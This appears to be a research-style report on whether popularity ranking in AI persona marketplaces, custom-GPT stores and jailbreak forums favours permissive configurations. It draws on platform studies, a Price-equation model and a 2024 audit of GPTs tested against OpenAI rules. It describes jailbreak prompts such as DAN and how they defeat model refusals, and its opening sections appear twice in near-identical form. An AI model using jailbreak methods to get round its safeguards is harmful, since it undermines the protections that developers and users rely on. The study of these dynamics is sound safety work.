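# Does popularity ranking make shared AI personas, custom GPTs and jailbreak prompts more permissive?

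## What do people share in these marketplaces, and what decides which items are seen?

A chatbot such as ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program that a company has trained on a large amount of text and then trained further to be helpful and to refuse certain requests. Most users cannot retrain the model, but they can use a page of instructions to give it a name, a personality, a speciality and guidance on what it should and should not do. Many people publish their instructions for others to use. A package of instructions, files and tool settings is called a configuration, and the model it runs on is called the base model.

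The larger sites hold hundreds of thousands of configurations or more, far more than anyone will scroll through, so the sites have to put them in some order. The obvious way is to use a popularity signal, which is a public count of chats, votes, ratings or downloads. This matters for safety because configurations differ in permissiveness, which is how readily they give answers that the base model would refuse to give or the site's rules prohibit. If users prefer permissive configurations and a site lists the most popular ones first, the top of the list could be more permissive than the site as a whole. The evidence on whether this happens comes from three different kinds of site.

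### The GPT Store, character platforms and jailbreak forums

In January 2024, OpenAI opened the GPT Store, a marketplace for "GPTs", which are versions of its chatbot ChatGPT that people have set up for particular purposes. According to OpenAI's launch announcement, *Introducing the GPT Store*, users had created over 3 million GPTs in two months, though they had not published them all. Code Tutor, a programming tutor from the education company Khan Academy, was one of the first that OpenAI featured and is a fair example of what the company had in mind.

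Character platforms are built around company and play rather than tasks. Users invent a persona, or borrow one from a film, an anime series or real life, and other users chat with it. *Benchmarking and Understanding Safety Risks in AI Character Platforms* (Wei, Zhang and Tyson, 2025) lists monthly visits for 16 such sites, using figures from a web directory. Character.AI had more than 100 million, JanitorAI 102.8 million, SpicyChat 34.4 million and Chub AI 10.6 million. One widely known Character.AI persona, which impersonated Daenerys Targaryen from the series *Game of Thrones*, figures in a lawsuit over the suicide of a 14-year-old boy who had talked with it intensively in his last weeks.

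Jailbreak prompts are texts that people write to make a model answer requests its developer trained it to refuse. People share them on forums such as Reddit, chat servers and prompt-sharing websites. The classic example is "DAN", short for "Do Anything Now", a family of prompts that spread on Reddit from the end of 2022. On Reddit, each item is a post with a title and a text to copy, along with votes and comments from people who have tried it.

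In *GPTRACKER*, Shen, Shen and colleagues found a GPT in the GPT Store whose name ended in "JAILBROKEN", which its builder had created in May 2024. So the same sort of product can be a forum post on one site and a store listing on another, with a different popularity signal on each.

### What a creator can set, and what outsiders can read

The main part of a GPT is its instructions, or system prompt, which the model receives before the user's first message. As OpenAI's *GPTs in ChatGPT* explains, the creator can also add example questions, upload reference files, and switch on tools such as web search or image generation. A GPT can connect to outside services too, but most GPTs consist of a prompt and some of OpenAI's own tools. In the 2024 data of Shen and colleagues, 23.8% of ordinary GPTs (those they had not classed as misuse) had uploaded files, and 2.58% had a connection to an external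 service chosen by the builder.

A Character.AI persona is also mostly text. Lee and Joseph (2025), in *A large-scale analysis of public-facing, community-built chatbots on Character.AI*, describe the fields a creator can fill in: a short description for the listings, a greeting that opens the conversation, a long description of up to 500 characters and a "definition" of up to 32,000. They collected over 3 million character pages between July 2024 and January 2025 and found a definition on only 4% of them. They infer that creators rarely write one, but creators might also rarely leave one visible, since Wei and colleagues report that most characters and platforms do not reveal the full definition.

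The creator of a GPT can try to steer the base model, but does not change its weights (the numbers fixed by training) or the refusals it learned in training. The company that runs the model can change it. When OpenAI retires a model, it automatically switches the GPTs that used it to a similar current one, so a GPT can become more or less permissive without anyone editing it. The base model matters even more on character platforms, because many of these companies run models they have fine-tuned (trained a little further) to stay in character and to talk more freely, including about sex. Some also let the user pick the model. When a character on such a site answers a question that ChatGPT would refuse, it is often unclear how much of that is due to the character rather than the model.

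Outsiders can seldom judge how permissive a GPT is by reading its configuration. Creators who share a GPT with selected people can let them view its settings, but creators who publish in the store don't have this option, according to OpenAI's *Sharing and publishing GPTs*. The public sees the name, icon, description, category, tools and example questions, along with any ratings and some details about the builder. Shen and colleagues found that each listing's data included a field for the system prompt, but it was empty for everyone except the builder. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) still obtained the system prompts of about 90% of the 7,706 popular GPTs they examined in early 2024, as they report in *A First Look at GPT Apps*. But most research on permissiveness relies on judging either what a listing advertises or how the configured model answers questions.

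Jailbreak forums are the exception because users have to copy the prompts, which means they can read them. Anyone can compare two versions of a prompt and see what changed. In the GPT Store or on Character.AI, someone who wants to imitate an item can usually see only its public listing.

### How an item gets seen

The GPT Store has never offered a complete public list of its contents, so Shen and colleagues searched it for the 10,000 most common English words every two weeks from March to October 2024. They found 755,297 GPTs. The store's home page displayed around 200 featured or trending ones, or about one for every 3,800 they found.

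Users had to find anything else through search, a direct link or one of the store's unofficial directories. *GPTs Window Shopping* (Zhao, Ikram and Kaafar, 2024) describes a keyword search that revealed only 12 more GPTs at a time and an explore page that showed the top 12 in each category. Zhang and colleagues, whose study ran to October 2024, report the top 16 in each of seven categories, or 112 places in total.

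OpenAI's launch announcement mentioned a community leaderboard of "popular and trending" GPTs but gave no formula for either word. Users could see a GPT's rounded number of conversations (such as "6K+") and its average rating, if it had one. In Zhao and colleagues' data from early 2024, 90.78% of GPTs had no ratings, so for most of them the conversation count was the only public sign of what other people thought. Builders also had a reason to care about the count, because OpenAI had announced that it would pay builders in the United States according to how much people used their GPTs. They had little other feedback, since OpenAI does not let builders read users' conversations with their GPTs.

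Character platforms show a popularity count on each profile, but some count chat sessions and others count messages. A message count favors characters that keep a few people talking for hours, while a session count favors those that many people try once, so the "most popular" characters may be of different kinds on different sites. Listings also vary with each user's settings. Most of the platforms in the study by Wei and colleagues ask new users which gender of character they want to see and whether to hide adult content. Characters hidden by the adult filter still collect chats from users who leave it off.

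On jailbreak forums, votes and comments, along with recency, do much to determine which posts people see. Voting takes less effort than having a conversation, and a vote can mean that the prompt worked or only that the post was funny.

Attention is extremely uneven wherever anyone has measured it. In Shen and colleagues' 2024 data, 89.42% of ordinary GPTs had 100 or fewer interactions. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the top 1% of GPTs drew 90% of daily interactions. On Character.AI, Lee and Joseph found that 1.6% of the characters in their sample, roughly 48,000, accounted for over 80% of all interactions. They started from creators featured on the home page and followed the links between users, so the sample may over-represent well-connected creators. Zhao and colleagues report that the GPTs at the top of the store's categories took about 33.7% of all recorded conversations. This last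 figure is less certain, because the paper puts the group at 0.36% of its GPTs. That would be some 1,200 items, many more than twelve per category can supply.

When a short list orders items by use, people see the listed items and try them, which raises the counts that keep those items on the list. An equally good item in position 17 is found only by people who search for the right word. This effect follows from the design, but these numbers are a snapshot and cannot show how much of the skew it causes. A few items may simply be better than the rest, or may already have an audience through a well-known company or an existing fandom.

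### Three things that "permissive" can mean

Studies of these sites use words like "misused", "unsafe" and "jailbroken". I think these are better treated as different properties that sometimes coincide than as points on one scale.

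## What do people share in these marketplaces, and what decides which items are seen?

A chatbot such as ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program that a company has trained on a very large body of text and then trained further to be helpful and to refuse certain requests. Most users cannot retrain the model, but they can write instructions that give it a name, a personality, a speciality and some guidance on what it should and should not do. Many people publish their instructions for others to use. In this report, a configuration is a package of instructions, files and tool settings, and the base model is the model it runs on.

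The larger sites hold hundreds of thousands of configurations or more, too many for anyone to scroll through, so the sites have to put them in some order. The obvious way is to use a popularity signal, a public count of chats, votes, ratings or downloads. This matters for safety because configurations differ in permissiveness, which is how readily they give answers that the base model would refuse or the site's rules forbid. If users prefer permissive configurations and a site ranks by popularity, the top of the list could end up more permissive than the site as a whole. The evidence on whether this happens comes from three rather different kinds of site.

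### The GPT Store, character platforms and jailbreak forums

OpenAI opened the GPT Store in January 2024. A "GPT" here is a version of ChatGPT that somebody has set up for a particular purpose. According to the launch announcement, *Introducing the GPT Store*, users had created over 3 million GPTs in two months, though they had not published all of them. Khan Academy's Code Tutor, which teaches programming, was one of the first that OpenAI featured.

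Character platforms offer company and play rather than help with tasks. Users invent a persona, or borrow one from a film, an anime series or real life, and other users chat with it. *Benchmarking and Understanding Safety Risks in AI Character Platforms* (Wei, Zhang and Tyson, 2025) lists monthly visits for 16 such sites, using figures from a web directory: more than 100 million for Character.AI, 102.8 million for JanitorAI, 34.4 million for SpicyChat and 10.6 million for Chub AI. A lawsuit over the suicide of a 14-year-old boy involves a Character.AI persona imitating Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*, with which he had talked intensively in his last weeks.

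People write jailbreak prompts to make a model answer requests that its developer trained it to refuse. They share these prompts on forums such as Reddit, on chat servers and on prompt-sharing websites. The classic example is "DAN", short for "Do Anything Now", a family of prompts that spread on Reddit from the end of 2022. Each Reddit post has a title and a text to copy, and other users can vote and comment on it.

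The same kind of product can appear as a forum post on one site and as a store listing on another, with a different popularity signal on each. For example, *GPTRACKER*, by Shen, Shen and colleagues, describes a GPT in the GPT Store with the word "JAILBROKEN" in its name, which its builder created in May 2024.

### What a creator can set, and what outsiders can read

The main part of a GPT is its instructions, or system prompt, which the model receives before the user's first message. According to OpenAI's *GPTs in ChatGPT*, the creator can also add example questions to get users started, upload reference files, and switch on tools such as web search or image generation. A GPT can also connect to outside services chosen by its creator, but most GPTs consist of a prompt and some of OpenAI's own tools. In Shen and colleagues' 2024 data, 23.8% of ordinary GPTs (those they had not classed as misuse)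 had uploaded files and 2.58% had a connection to an outside service.

A Character.AI persona is also mostly text. Lee and Joseph (2025), in *A large-scale analysis of public-facing, community-built chatbots on Character.AI*, report that creators can write a short description for the listings, a greeting that opens the conversation, a long description of up to 500 characters and a "definition" of up to 32,000. They collected over 3 million character pages between July 2024 and January 2025 and found a definition on only 4% of them. They infer that creators rarely write one, but it might also mean that creators rarely leave one visible, since Wei and colleagues report that most characters and platforms do not reveal the full definition.

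The creator of a GPT can try to steer the base model, but does not change its weights (the numbers set during training) or the refusals it learned in training. The company that runs the base model can change it. When OpenAI retires a model, it automatically switches the GPTs that used it to a similar current one, so a GPT can become more or less permissive even if nobody edits it. The base model matters even more on character platforms, because many of these companies run models that they have fine-tuned (trained a little further) to stay in character and to talk more freely, including about sex. Some also let the user pick the model. When a character on such a site answers a question that ChatGPT would refuse, it is often unclear how much of the difference is due to the character and how much to the base model.

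Outsiders can seldom read a configuration to find out how permissive it is. A creator who shares a GPT with selected people can let them view its settings, but this option is not available for GPTs published in the store, according to OpenAI's *Sharing and publishing GPTs*. The public sees the name, icon, description, category, tools and example questions, along with any ratings and some details about the builder. Shen and colleagues found that each listing's data included a system prompt field, which was empty for everyone except the builder. However, in *A First Look at GPT Apps*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) obtained the system prompts of about 90% of the 7,706 popular GPTs they examined in early 2024. Without the prompt, researchers usually have to judge permissiveness from what the listing advertises or from how the configuration answers their questions.

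Users of jailbreak forums have to copy a prompt to use it, so they can read its text, and anyone can compare two versions to see what changed. In the GPT Store or on Character.AI, someone who wants to imitate an item can usually see only its public listing.

### How an item gets seen

The GPT Store had no complete public list of its contents in 2024, so Shen and colleagues searched it with the 10,000 most common English words every two weeks from March to October and collected 755,297 GPTs. The store's home page displayed around 200 featured or trending GPTs, about one for every 3,800 collected.

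*GPTs Window Shopping* (Zhao, Ikram and Kaafar, 2024) describes an explore page that showed the top 12 GPTs in each category. Zhang and colleagues, whose study ran to October 2024, report the top 16 in each of seven categories, or 112 places in total. People had to find everything else by search, through a direct link, or in an unofficial directory. The keyword search described in *GPTs Window Shopping* revealed only 12 more GPTs at a time.

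At launch, OpenAI advertised a community leaderboard of "popular and trending" GPTs but gave no formula for either term. Users could see a rounded number of conversations (such as "6K+") and an average rating. In the early 2024 data of Zhao and colleagues, 90.78% of GPTs had no ratings, so for most of them the conversation count was the only public sign of what other people thought. Builders also had a reason to care about the count, because OpenAI had announced that it would start paying builders in the United States according to how much people used their GPTs. They had little other feedback, since OpenAI does not let builders read users' conversations with their GPTs.

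Character platforms show a popularity count on each profile, but some count chat sessions and others count messages. A character that a few people talk to for hours can rank high by messages but low by sessions, so the "most popular" characters on two sites may be of different kinds. Users also see different listings depending on their settings. Most of the platforms that Wei and colleagues studied ask new users which gender of character they want to see and whether to hide adult content. Characters hidden by the adult filter stay on the site and can still collect chats from users who have left the filter off.

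Votes, comments and recency do much to determine which posts people see on jailbreak forums. Voting takes less effort than having a conversation, and people may vote for a post because the prompt worked or only because the post was funny.

Attention is extremely uneven in both the GPT Store and Character.AI. In the 2024 data of Shen and colleagues, 89.42% of ordinary GPTs had 100 or fewer interactions. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the top 1% of GPTs drew 90% of daily interactions. On Character.AI, Lee and Joseph found that 1.6% of the characters in their sample, roughly 48,000, received over 80% of all interactions. Their sample may over-represent well-connected creators, because they started from creators whose characters appeared on the home page and followed the links between users. Zhao and colleagues report that the GPTs at the top of the store's categories took about 33.7% of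 all recorded conversations. That figure is less certain, because they also report that this group made up 0.36% of their GPTs, which would be about 1,200 items, far more than the categories could supply at twelve each.

A short list that ranks items by use reinforces its own counts. People try the items they see on the list, which raises the counts that keep those items there, while an equally good item just below the cutoff reaches only people who search for the right word. These numbers can't show how strong that effect is, because they are a snapshot of a skewed distribution, and a few items may be better than the rest or may arrive with an audience from a well-known company or an existing fandom.

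### Three things that "permissive" can mean

Studies of these sites use words like "misused", "unsafe" and "jailbroken". These words describe different properties rather than points on one scale, though the same item sometimes has more than one of them.

One sense of "permissive" is that an item breaks its store's rules. When the GPT Store opened, OpenAI's policy barred GPTs dedicated to romantic companionship, so a virtual girlfriend was a violation there, while the same text would be ordinary on SpicyChat. Shen and colleagues drew up a list of forbidden scenarios from OpenAI's policies and classed 2,051 GPTs as misuse based on their names, descriptions and example questions. These included sports-betting advisers and a handful of GPTs about immigration law. The base model would probably discuss most of those topics readily, so a GPT can be permissive by the store's standard without doing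 anything that plain ChatGPT would not.

Wei and colleagues use an unsafety score to measure how often a character answers dangerous questions. The score is the share of a fixed set of 5,000 test questions to which the character gives an answer judged unsafe. The questions come from SALAD-Bench, a public test collection covering 16 categories that range from toxic content to fraud and illegal activities. A separate model rates each answer from 1 to 5, and a rating of 3 or higher counts as unsafe. Adult content does not count against a character if the platform permits it, so even this score depends slightly on each site's rules.

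A jailbreak prompt succeeds if it gets a model to answer something the model would otherwise refuse. Its success depends on the model and the version, so the same prompt may stop working after the developer updates the model. A character on a platform with a loosely restricted model may have no refusals to overcome, so it can get a high unsafety score without containing anything that resembles a jailbreak.

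A configuration can also be permissive in any of these ways without doing harm. Fiction is the clearest example. A murderer in a detective story lies and makes threats, and a judge that reads one answer at a time may well mark these as unsafe. Wei and colleagues write that a world of only inoffensive characters "would lack depth", and they do not want platforms to eliminate every unsafe conversation. A rise in permissiveness therefore doesn't always mean a rise in danger. But fiction can still be dangerous, because accurate instructions for making a poison also work outside the story.

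### The platforms in late 2026

The GPT Store and Character.AI, the source of most of the figures above, may both be gone within months. OpenAI is retiring custom GPTs. By August 18, 2026, it had stopped personal accounts from creating or publishing new ones, as a user noted in the OpenAI forum thread *Custom GPT does not reuse an Action response* (2026). For most large business customers on the Enterprise plan, creation ended on October 26. Existing GPTs still work in early December, but the standard retirement date is December 11, 2026, with an extension to February 11, 2027 for certain workspaces. OpenAI's *Custom GPT retirement and migration FAQ* applies the change to all ChatGPT plans, but its detailed dates are for Enterprise, and other plans' dates may differ.

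Plugins are taking the place of GPTs. A plugin combines reusable instructions, which OpenAI calls skills, with connections to other apps, and creators can move a GPT's instructions and files into one. Popularity still plays a role. OpenAI's *Plugins in ChatGPT* lists a "Popular" category next to "New & Noteworthy" in the plugin directory, but gives no formula for "Popular". ChatGPT may also suggest a plugin during a conversation, and it calls installed plugins by itself when they seem relevant. OpenAI reviews public plugins before they can appear in the directory, according to its *Upload and submit your plugin*. The potential audience is large, as OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users. Access to a public GPT does not guarantee access to the plugin that replaces it, so the directory will not simply reproduce the old store, and findings about the store from 2024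 do not describe what users see now.

The Decoder's *Character.ai keeps young people glued to their smartphones* reports that Character.AI had over 20 million monthly active users in October 2024, and that its chief executive said they spent an average of 80 minutes a day on the service. On October 12, 2026, the company announced that it had filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy to sell itself under court supervision. The platform is still running, and the company hopes to find a buyer who will continue it but will shut it down if no suitable bid arrives, according to the Character.AI team's statement, *An Update on Character.ai* (2026). Webrazzi's *İflas eden Character.AI, 21 milyon kullanıcının verilerini 10 milyon dolara satabilir* (2026), a Turkish news report of December 2, says that data on 21 million users, including chat histories, may be sold separately for $10 million, and that the attorneys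 general of 42 US states object.

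## How could ranking by popularity favour permissive configurations?

A site that ranks by popularity could promote permissive configurations without anyone intending it. Suppose several people publish a pirate captain on a character platform. Most of the captains change the subject when a user asks how to pick a lock, but one explains how. If users like that captain slightly better, it gets more chats in its first week, the site moves it up the list, and more people find it. The next person who wants to publish a pirate looks at the top of the list for ideas. The new pirate will probably resemble the one that explains lock-picking, and if enough creators do the same, pirates in general become more permissive.

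In this explanation, creators vary their configurations, users choose among them, ranking amplifies the early choices, and creators copy what ranks highly. A similar explanation could fit almost any trait, so we should check how well each step holds up and what would happen if one failed.

### From early choices to copies

On a ranked site, a vote changes what the next visitor sees. *Good Question!* (2026), a study of upvotes on the programming site Stack Overflow, cites an earlier experiment on a social news site in which a single positive vote raised an item's final rating by 25%. But ranking can amplify a chance result as easily as a real preference. Salganik, Dodds and Watts, in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, found that songs' success became more unequal and harder to predict when people could see what others had downloaded.

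People also tend to build on what is already popular. *Popularity Feedback Constrains Innovation in Cultural Markets* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,008 people chose an image to build on from a market and added a drawing of their own. When they could see how popular the images were, they chose popular ones more often and made smaller changes to them.

Some evidence suggests the same habit exists in the stores. Xie, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *LLM App Squatting and Cloning*, searched for imitations among 785,129 items from six stores, including the GPT Store, Character.AI and FlowGPT. Starting from an unofficial ranking of the top 1,000 GPTs, they found 5,834 others with slightly altered versions of those names, and the higher-ranked GPTs had more imitators. Some of these must be coincidences, since the names included "Python" and "Essay writing assistant". When the researchers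 excluded GPTs with very common names, 2,871 imitators remained.

Items with similar names can still behave differently, though. In the GPT Store, 7,570 GPTs had exactly the same description as another item. But of the roughly 10,000 GPTs whose instructions Xie and colleagues could compare, only 0.21% nearly matched another item's instructions, compared with 5.84% on FlowGPT. One likely reason is that the GPT Store hides instructions, so an imitator has to guess them and may not reproduce whatever made the original permissive.

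### What selection requires

Selection happens when a population changes because people use, keep or copy variants with a certain trait more than others. The biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for natural selection that also apply to configurations: variants must differ in the trait, copies must resemble their originals, and the trait must correlate with success. Configurations clearly differ in permissiveness, and people copy them, though not always closely. The third condition, that permissiveness correlates with success, is the least certain.

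Even without ranking, permissive characters would get more chats and probably more imitators if users wanted them and found them by search. Ranking can enlarge an existing advantage, and it can also create a large one from a few lucky early clicks.

### The Price equation

George Price, working in London on problems in evolutionary biology, derived an equation that splits the change in a trait's average into two parts. Let z be the permissiveness of a listing and w the number of copies it leaves in the next round of listings. Then:

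change in mean z = Cov(w, z) / mean w + E(w × Δz) / mean w

Cov(w, z) is the covariance between copies and permissiveness. It is positive if more permissive listings tend to leave more copies, and negative if they tend to leave fewer. Dividing by the mean number of copies removes the effect of growth, because doubling every listing's copies makes the site larger without changing the mix of listings. This first term is the part of the change that comes from some listings leaving more copies than others.

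The second term is transmission change, the difference between a configuration and the copies people make of it. Δz is how much more permissive the copies are than their original, and E is the average over all originals. Multiplying by w gives more weight to originals with more copies, because their changes make up more of the next round.

Suppose a site has 100 listings at three levels of permissiveness, and the more permissive ones are copied more often. Each new round of listings replaces the old one, so a listing that is copied once neither spreads nor disappears.

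| Permissiveness (z) | Listings now | Copies each (w) | Next round | Next round if the site first removes half of the most permissive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50 | 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 30 | 1.2 | 36 | 36 |
| 0.8 | 20 | 1.5 | 30 | 15 |
| **Mean permissiveness** | 0.41 | | 0.448 | 0.396 |

If the copies are exact, the second term is zero. The covariance is 0.0444 and the mean number of copies is 1.16, so mean permissiveness rises by 0.0444 / 1.16, or about 0.038, from 0.41 to 0.448. At the same copying rates, it would reach about 0.74 after ten rounds. It could not pass 0.8, the highest permissiveness on the site, unless someone wrote a more permissive configuration, because selection only changes the mix of existing configurations.

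If moderators remove ten of the twenty most permissive listings before anyone copies them, the mean falls to 0.396, even though users' tastes have not changed. Removing eight would be enough to stop the rise. Users may therefore prefer permissive items even on a site whose average permissiveness stays flat.

Changes made during copying can also cancel the rise. Suppose the site removes nothing, but every copy is 0.05 milder than its original, perhaps because creators tone down what they borrow or because the copies run on a stricter base model. The first term is still about +0.038, but the second is −0.05, so the mean falls to about 0.398.

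Copies could just as well be more permissive than their originals, if creators exaggerate whatever they think made an item popular. The effect depends on whether the changes lean in one direction, and in a related setting they do. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) traced the ancestry of models on Hugging Face, a site where people publish AI models and modified versions of them. Judging by their labels, two models fine-tuned from the same parent resembled each other more than they resembled the parent, as one would expect if different people tend to make the same changes. Licences, for example, tended to move from restrictive to permissive, but licences set the legal terms of reuse and have nothing to do with refusals.

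The first term of the equation is useful even for a single snapshot, with no copying. If w is the number of chats each character receives, then Cov(w, z) / mean w is the difference between average permissiveness weighted by chats and the plain average over all listings. With the numbers in the table, the plain average would be 0.41 and the chat-weighted average would be 0.448. The characters users chat with can therefore be more permissive on average than the site's listings, even if the listings never change.

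### Selection for a trait and selection of a trait

A positive covariance doesn't show why the permissive items do better. The philosopher Elliott Sober (2008), in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*, distinguishes selection *for* a trait, where having the trait causes success, from selection *of* a trait, where the individuals that have it do better on average for whatever reason. He imagines a batch of marbles in which all the round ones are red and none of the square ones are. If someone pours them through a filter with round holes, only red marbles come out. But the filter selects for roundness, not redness, because a round green marble would also have gone through.

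Something similar could happen with villains. Someone who writes a convincing crime boss will probably tell the model to be ruthless, stay in character and never lecture. Those instructions may also make the character willing to explain money laundering, even if few users ask about it. Users who choose the character for its menace would then also push a persona that is more permissive about crime up the ranking. Romantic personas could work the same way, if an instruction to be devoted and never turn the user away also weakens refusals on other subjects.

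The average permissiveness rises in either case, and the character gives the same answers to anyone who does ask. But the two cases call for different responses. If users come for the menace, a platform could train its model to keep the menace and refuse the practical instructions, probably without losing many users. If they come for the instructions, the same change would make the characters less attractive, and creators would have a reason to work around it. A correlation between permissiveness and popularity can't distinguish the two cases. One way to do so would be to publish two versions of the same villain that differ only in how they handle requests for practical instructions, give them equal exposure and count the chats.

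### Does engagement rise near the line?

The best-known argument that people are drawn to content near a limit comes from Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive. He made it in a November 2018 note, *A Blueprint for Content Governance and Enforcement*, which Facebook (2020) later circulated to a Dutch working group on misinformation. Zuckerberg wrote that, on average, people engage more with a post the closer it gets to breaking the site's rules, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content". His examples included revealing photos that stop short of nudity and offensive posts that fall outside the company's definition of hate speech. He thought the same might be true of the groups people join, which are closer than single posts to a character that users return to.

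If this is right, creators who want attention have a reason to publish things that only just stay within the rules. Stricter rules would not remove that incentive if, as Zuckerberg thought, the pattern appears wherever the company draws the line. He preferred to demote such posts, which means showing them less often without removing them.

The note cites Facebook's own research but gives no figures for the curve. Newslaundry (2021) describes an internal Facebook memo from April 2019 that also claimed borderline content gets more interaction than benign posts. According to the memo, borderline content also got ten times as many views as content that clearly broke the rules. The comparison of views is weak evidence because Facebook tries to remove rule-breaking posts, so they have less time to be viewed.

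Researchers have tested a related idea, that people use a site less when they see less offensive content, and their results conflict. In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) recruited 742 people to install a browser extension. It hid toxic text on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks for a randomly chosen group, whose time on Facebook fell by 9.2% relative to the average. But *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) found no such effect in two trials on the neighbourhood network Nextdoor, each with 100,000 users. The second trial cut views of offensive posts by 95%, yet people visited, read and posted about as much as before. The sites may explain part of the difference, because Nextdoor's users appear under their real names and talk to people who live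 nearby. The browser extension also used a much lower threshold for toxicity, so it probably hid milder posts too.

Both experiments measured how much people used a site overall, but a ranking depends on how items do against each other, which neither experiment tested directly. People might spend just as long on Nextdoor without offensive posts and still open those posts first when they are there. A survey experiment by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues comes closer to testing this. Among 4,120 people, those who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to open the comments. There was also some evidence that people wanted more money to read a hateful post than a similar neutral one, which fits Zuckerberg's remark that people engage with things they dislike.

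I would be careful about applying any of this directly to characters.

People can see at a glance that a post is provocative, but they may only discover that a character is permissive when they ask it something a stricter character would refuse. Users who never ask such a question can't prefer the character for its answer, though they may notice that it seldom breaks off a scene. On jailbreak forums, by contrast, a prompt's whole purpose is to get around a model's refusals.

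### Creators who compete for engagement

Zuckerberg's argument concerns one creator's incentive. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) models several creators responding to that incentive at once. Each creator publishes one item and decides how much effort to put into quality and how much into tricks such as clickbait. Both raise engagement, but tricks take less effort for the same gain. Users like quality and dislike tricks, and they leave if they would rather do something else than consume the item. The platform shows each user the most engaging item that the user would accept.

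One example in the paper is sensationalism on Twitter. If q is quality and g is the amount of sensationalism, the engagement score is q + g. The creator's effort is q + γg, where γ is less than 1 because sensationalism takes less effort than quality. The user's benefit is q − g/t + α, where t is the user's tolerance for sensationalism and α is the value of a post that took no effort. The user accepts the post only if this benefit is at least zero.

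Creators add sensationalism first because it takes little effort, but beyond some point they must also add quality or the user will leave. For a user with t = 2 and α = 1, a post can have 2 units of sensationalism and no quality, but 4 units of sensationalism require 1 unit of quality, and 6 require 2. If all users have the same tolerance, more sensational posts are therefore at least as high in quality as less sensational ones. Competition also removes most of the user's benefit, because creators keep adding sensationalism until the post is barely worth reading. In some cases, users would be better off if the platform chose at random among the posts they would accept.

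Immorlica and colleagues checked the link between tricks and quality with survey data from 1,730 Twitter users, treating an angry tone as the trick and likes as a measure of quality. Angrier tweets had more likes, but the correlation was weak, at 0.131 in the feed ranked by engagement and 0.086 in the chronological feed. Likes are a rough measure of quality, because some people like a tweet for its anger.

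Permissiveness, like sensationalism, takes little effort to add. A few lines of instructions may be enough to loosen a character, while a good backstory and a distinctive voice take work. But the model depends on users disliking the feature that is easy to add, and many users may enjoy a permissive character. In that case, creators would have no need to balance permissiveness with quality, and the people harmed may be outsiders who never see the chat. The result that users are worse off than under random choice would not carry over either.

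Under this model, if ambitious creators invest in both good writing and permissiveness, the most popular characters could be the most permissive ones even though users came for the writing. Anyone studying these sites could then mistake permissiveness for the cause of the characters' popularity.

### How much could be chance?

Items can become popular through chance copying alone, so it helps to know what that looks like before looking for other explanations. *Random drift and culture change* (Bentley, Hahn and Shennan, 2004) describes a simple model of this process, called neutral drift, in which no trait is favoured. At each step, every person copies the choice of someone picked at random from the previous step, except for a small share of people who invent something new. Common variants get more copies only because there are more of them to copy.

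This is enough to produce a few huge successes and many failures. With 250 people and an innovation rate of 0.8% per step, two people picked at random will have the same variant about one time in five, even though no variant is better than any other. Bentley and colleagues found that the model reproduced the uneven popularity of American first names, patents and the decorations on prehistoric German pottery.

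The skewed figures from the GPT Store and Character.AI are therefore not evidence of selection. A ranked list differs from the model because items at the top get attention out of proportion to their share, but this only increases the skew and does not favour permissive items over strict ones.

Neutral drift is a good null model, the explanation to rule out first, because it has a clear implication for traits. Nobody can predict which new items will become popular, but the average popularity of all items created at about the same time should stay level. Permissive items should do no better on average than strict ones of the same age. A single site can still differ from this pattern by luck, especially if a handful of characters receive most of the chats and two or three of them happen to be permissive. Researchers need data on many items, preferably from several sites, to distinguish luck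 from a preference for permissive items.

They also need data over time, because a skewed distribution can fit the neutral model even when the history behind it does not. Kandler and Shennan (2013) later examined how the popularity of pottery decorations changed in early Neolithic Central Europe, the same period and region as the German pottery, and concluded that neutral drift did not adequately describe the changes.

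### What the data should show

If popularity favours permissive configurations, popular items should be more permissive than other items on the same site when researchers test them in the same way. Under neutral drift, there should be no gap on average. The fairest comparison is between items of similar age, because older characters have had longer to accumulate chats. Comparing items within a genre would also help. If popular villains are no more permissive than obscure villains, the gap across the whole site may only reflect users' taste for villains.

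The average permissiveness of what the site lists or what people use should also rise over time (a permissive shift). This is a harder test because it requires creators to copy permissive items and the copies to stay permissive. A site could have a large gap between popular and obscure items for years without any rise, if creators don't copy the popular items or moderators remove enough of the copies. A rise could also come from a change of base model rather than from selection, so researchers would have to test old and new configurations on the same model.

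Finally, both effects should be smaller where ranking is weaker, for example where people mostly arrive through search or direct links. *Reducing Popularity Influence by Addressing Position Bias* (2024) gives some reason to expect this, because it found that correcting for shoppers' habit of looking at some positions more than others spread visibility and interactions more evenly across products on an online shopping site. If permissive configurations do just as well without prominent rankings, users are probably seeking them out, and ranking adds little. Comparing sites is a rough test, since they also differ in their users, rules and base models. Showing randomly chosen users of one site a different order would be a much cleaner test.

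## Do rule-breaking custom GPTs attract more users than compliant ones?

Data from the GPT Store in 2024 and early 2025 don't show that the most-used GPTs break OpenAI's rules more often than obscure ones, as we would expect if popularity favoured permissive configurations. The most direct comparison found a very small difference, with popular GPTs probably breaking the rules slightly less often. But the studies measured several different traits, and none directly tested whether users prefer GPTs that answer what plain ChatGPT would refuse.

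### Testing 782 GPTs against three rules

Rodriguez, Seymour and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer Chatbots*, tested GPTs they found in the store in late November and early December 2024. They searched for five keywords in each of three areas: romance (such as "girlfriend" and "relationship"), cybersecurity (such as "hacking" and "coding") and academic work (such as "homework" and "exam"). OpenAI prohibited academic dishonesty and compromising other people's privacy, as well as romantic companions. The search returned 821 GPTs, and 782 were left after the researchers excluded those that had no description or ran into technical errors.

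An AI model then used each GPT's description to write five questions that directly asked for something the relevant rule prohibits. Another AI model judged the answers against a longer version of the rule, which the researchers wrote because OpenAI's wording was short and ambiguous. A GPT failed if it violated the rule even once, because the aim was to find out whether it could produce prohibited content, not how often it did.

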